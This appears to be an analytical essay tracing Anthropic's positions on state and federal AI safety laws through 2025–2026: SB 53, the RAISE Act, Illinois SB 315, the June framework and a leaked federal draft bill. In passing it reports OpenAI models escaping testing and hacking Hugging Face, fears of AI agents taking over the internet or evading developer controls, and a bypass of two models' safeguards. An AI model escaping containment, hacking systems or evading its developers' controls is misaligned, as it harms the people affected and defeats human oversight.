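Opponents of regulation saw the company's support for these laws as self-interested. In June 2025, Reason had already argued that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic from competition. The most prominent attack came on 14 October from David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means an industry bending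 regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

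Amodei published a longer answer on 21 October. He pointed out that companies with less than $500 million in revenue were exempt from the requirement to publish safety protocols, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

The exemption is a good but incomplete answer to the claim about startups. Frazier (2026) noted in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups dispute whether revenue cut-offs spare them the burden of compliance. A small company that trained a model above the computing threshold would still have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but SB 53's $1 million fines apply only to large developers. No company needs a licence or the state's approval to release a model.

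Anthropic gained an advantage over large rivals because it already published most of the required documents. But any company with good practices benefits from a law that makes its competitors adopt them. The law also put the same duties on Anthropic. In December 2026, Amodei wrote that he had read economic theory on regulatory capture while working on SB 1047. He had concluded that capture happened in some industries, but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made basically no sense.

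Krishnan's complaint is stronger. Amodei himself noted that most leading American AI companies were headquartered in California, so a California law could set rules for much of the national industry. Anthropic replied that Congress could replace those rules with a federal standard whenever it agreed on one.

### The late amendments

Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that legislators had diluted the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. In a second analysis, from September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes it said legislators had made to address opponents' concerns. They had dropped the audits, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They had also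 removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

The July bill had protected all employees and contractors who reported a catastrophic risk. The final law leaves out contractors and covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who thought a model was dangerous would not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a company can create a serious danger without violating SB 53. Winshell (2025) criticised the narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

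Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the bill's text was amended. It asked that regulators be able to update the rules, which would have restored something like the power the Attorney General had lost. It did not ask for the audits, the larger fines or the broader whistleblower protection. In July 2024, it had wanted to exclude contractors from whistleblower protection.

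Amodei rejected the charge of dilution in his December 2026 post. He wrote that Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft that became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. He did not describe the draft's contents, so it is hard to judge how much of what Anthropic wanted was left out. But he was right that Anthropic had publicly treated SB 53 as a beginning, since its endorsement called the bill a foundation to build on.

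According to Amodei, passing SB 53 also allowed Anthropic to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and the company played a key part in the Illinois law. In August 2026, OpenAI, a former opponent, asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models had escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

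### New York and Illinois

New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours but has no whistleblower provisions. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, legislators removed independent audits from an early version after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. In January 2026, Amodei cited the RAISE Act and SB 53 as examples of laws that spared smaller companies. By June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the company as a supporter of the recent state transparency laws.

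Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 with the support of both Anthropic and OpenAI, kept its audit requirement. From 2028, large developers must have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, and the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 315 also requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, as SB 53 already does in California, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presented this as an advance on California's law.

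Anthropic had raised concerns about the Illinois bill. Rewind 93.5 reported that legislators responded to these and other concerns by clarifying who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Like New York, Illinois chose a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Anthropic had opposed such a deadline in 2024 but endorsed the bill.

The audits provide much of the verification that California had dropped. They check a company against its own framework, which largely avoids the problem Amodei worried about in 2024, that a state agency could use auditors to impose its own idea of reasonable care. It also means that a company with a weak framework can pass.

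## Mandatory testing and the leaked federal draft, 2026

The eighteen months that Anthropic gave governments to act in October 2024 ran out at the end of April 2026. By then, California's SB 53 had been in force for four months and New York had enacted the RAISE Act. Illinois's governor had not yet signed its bill, and Congress had passed nothing on catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that the modest ones that became law matched what companies already did.

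Anthropic's forecast of the danger was fairly accurate. In the month the deadline expired, the company was limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic at first offered it only to selected organisations that could use it to fix their own systems.

### From transparency to testing

In June 2026 Dario Amodei concluded that transparency was no longer enough. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had not asked for more earlier because it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them.

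He wrote in a footnote that this was also why he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. Anthropic had found with its own RSP that a fixed list of requirements becomes outdated. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. These problems are harder to correct in a law than in a company's policy.

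Amodei thought Mythos Preview had proved that the risks were real. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and models acting outside human control soon after that.

This test differs from the one he set in August 2024, when he wrote that prescriptive rules could make sense once developers knew which precautions worked. In June 2026 he argued mainly that the danger had arrived, and Anthropic conceded that a mature field of independent evaluators did not yet exist. The change is reasonable, since waiting for better knowledge makes sense only while the danger is some way off. But it also means that the danger came before the science was ready, and that possibility was the main weakness of Anthropic's 2024 case for waiting.

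Amodei modelled the new rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft. He wanted frontier models to be tested and audited as aircraft are, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that fell short. The comparison describes the powers he wanted better than the expertise available, because aviation inspectors can rely on decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering tests. Amodei also thought the comparison might stop fitting, and he expected that models would need stricter measures if they came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

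### The June framework

The details are in the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks:

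- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three

Every six months, a developer would publish a report on these risks that accounted for models it used only internally. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, work with the developer's most capable models, and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. This goes further than the Illinois audits because the evaluator would also judge how dangerous the models were.

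Anthropic had also changed its position on some smaller points. It now wanted whistleblower protection to cover contractors, whom it had asked California in July 2024 to leave out, and fines to grow with a company's global revenue.

It was less definite about how the government should block a model, and offered several options. Under one, an agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was biased, unqualified or given too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. A developer that refused to give evaluators proper access could therefore be barred from releasing its next model, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

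To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, with temporary orders for emergencies. They could also forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Anthropic took a position on preemption, a question it had left open in October 2024. It said Congress should override state law only if the federal regime met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework, and only for the specific functions the federal government had taken over.

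### The first essay on pacing

Three months later, Amodei (2026) went beyond testing, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow how fast they improved their models. His first reason was that AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable group of AI agents with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

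Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, just as government supervisors work alongside staff at some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

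Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was producing the worst outcomes, but objected to Amodei's role in setting the pace because Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good argument for having a government set the pace, but a weak one against slowing down.

### The leaked draft

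On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said that it represented the proposals in the June framework and that Congress should act on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The route from an evaluation to a blocking order had several steps:

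1. An evaluator registers with the Department of Commerce. It needs no licence, and the developer may pay it as long as the fee does not depend on the results.
2. The evaluator periodically examines the developer and its models. If it finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. Commerce petitions a federal court to block the model. It must make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.
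4. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It must also consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Judges often give some weight to an agency's technical judgment, but here they would decide the matter anew. The reporting deadline was also loose. It fell three days after an assessment ended, so an evaluator that found a serious danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could wait more than five weeks to report it.

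According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. That would have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had supported. No other federal agency or official could have suspended a model.

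The spokesperson's claim that the draft represented the June framework is only partly right:

| Subject | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences | Registration only |
| Evaluators' pay | Government or pooled funding suggested | Developer may pay |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds |
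| Who blocks | An agency, or a court at its request | A court, without deference |
| Preemption | Only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | State laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

Anthropic's June list of options included the requirement to go to court. In that list, "imminent" was only a reason for letting the government act faster, but in the draft it was a condition for acting at all.

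### The objections

Safety advocates compared the leaked draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A discussion draft of that bill, released in June, would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained then that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October, advocates were defending the version introduced in July as stronger than the leaked draft.

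In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) thought Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft had no standards or licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of the same problem in June, which it called "evaluator shopping", and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

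Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Apart from this clause, the two bills treated preemption of state law in much the same way.

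Hashim also objected that under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could tighten the rules. This was an odd choice for a company that expected AI to change within months, and it conflicted with Anthropic's request in 2025 that regulators be able to update California's rules. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, made government approval of private evaluators a minimum condition for any preemption, and the draft would not have met it.

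Hashim did find some of the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's. He praised those on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research.

Chen (陈, 2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the draft, criticized the thresholds, noting that no publicly known AI incident would have reached them. This is slightly unfair, because the court would judge the risk that a model posed, and a harmless incident can be evidence of a much larger danger. Imminence is the harder problem, because Amodei had just warned of enormous damage within six to twelve months, and a court might well not call that imminent.

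Chen also argued that established companies could comply with the rules most cheaply, while newcomers would face a high cost of entry. But by Chen's own count, only five companies were large enough to fall under the June framework, and most startups would have no obligations under it until they had grown a great deal.

### Why Anthropic wanted a court

Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government, and Anthropic did have reason to protect itself. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the two were already in court when the June framework came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That same month the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because someone had found a way around their safeguards.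 Anthropic shut off access to both, as Masnick reported on the technology blog Techdirt.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) drew the opposite lesson from that episode. He argued that the government could already take a model down, but only in a damaging and improvised way. He wanted it to have a formal power to block a model first, with the company able to challenge the block quickly in court. He took the danger of political abuse seriously, but thought an irreversible mistake was the greater danger, and that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of preventing one.

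Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days. He described the text as a translation of the June framework, written for a few congressional offices, that did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere.

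Cimino defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use that power. He compared the process to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, so Cimino's example allowed faster action than critics thought the draft did.

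Cimino said the thresholds came directly from California law and that he was open to changing them. The numbers match those in SB 53, but there they help define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, and a risk need only be foreseeable and material to count. A threshold that works for that purpose can be much too high for deciding when to stop a release.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei gave his own account in early December, in the same X reply in which he defended his record on SB 1047. According to the translation by Phoenix Technology (凤凰网), he said that congressional offices had asked for the June framework in legislative language, and that he had told his team to go ahead but had not read the result. He wrote that if it had been a serious attempt to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it.

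He took responsibility for two mistakes by Anthropic: packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and making the preemption too broad. He denied that the company advocated one thing in public and another in private.

The explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on these policies. Congressional offices also could not have known that Amodei had not read a text his company had given them. Mowshowitz had already pointed out that legislators read a draft bill as its sponsor's request, so even an informal draft can lower their expectations.

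Amodei claimed that agencies required to justify their decisions to a court tend to be stricter in practice than agencies with unlimited power to block a product, which often have no disciplined process and may end up approving products more easily. A law that sounds lenient may therefore turn out to be tough, he argued.

He gave no examples, and an agency that expects to lose in court may bring fewer cases instead of preparing them more carefully. His argument also doesn't address the main complaints about the draft. Congress could require Commerce to justify every block in court and still let the judge give weight to expert evidence, consider the harm of leaving the model available, and act before the danger is imminent.

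### The five measures

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would support five measures, which he had set out the week before. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented them as principles for federal legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models, including internally.
2. Advanced models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside each company with access like an employee's.
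4. A waiting period must slow the cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems.
5. Safety problems must be able to delay or block a release, so that development goes no faster than the safeguards allow.

The waiting period was the largest addition to the June framework. In October Cimino had said that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn the pacing ideas into legislation. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted, but did not really argue, that careful companies could make AI turn out well.

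In his December reply, Amodei added that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states. This went further than the June framework, which had allowed a strong federal law to replace state rules. He was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislative language again, and thought it might be better to give members of Congress an informal framework for their own bills. Anthropic would support state and federal bills, or propose amendments, depending on how well the bills matched the five principles.

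Opponents of regulation remained unpersuaded. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei was again asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". In September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Chen reported that Huang thought a company should fix a model it was unsure of while the industry as a whole went as fast as it could. That approach works if each company can tell when its own model is unsafe and is willing to hold it back. Amodei proposed outside evaluators because he did not want to rely on either condition.

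Some reactions were warmer, however. Karpf noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the September essay, and Amodei also had support from a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Some opponents were also less hostile to government blocking of models than their earlier arguments suggested. Masnick observed that venture capitalists who had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful AI models cheered when President Trump's export controls shut down Anthropic's.
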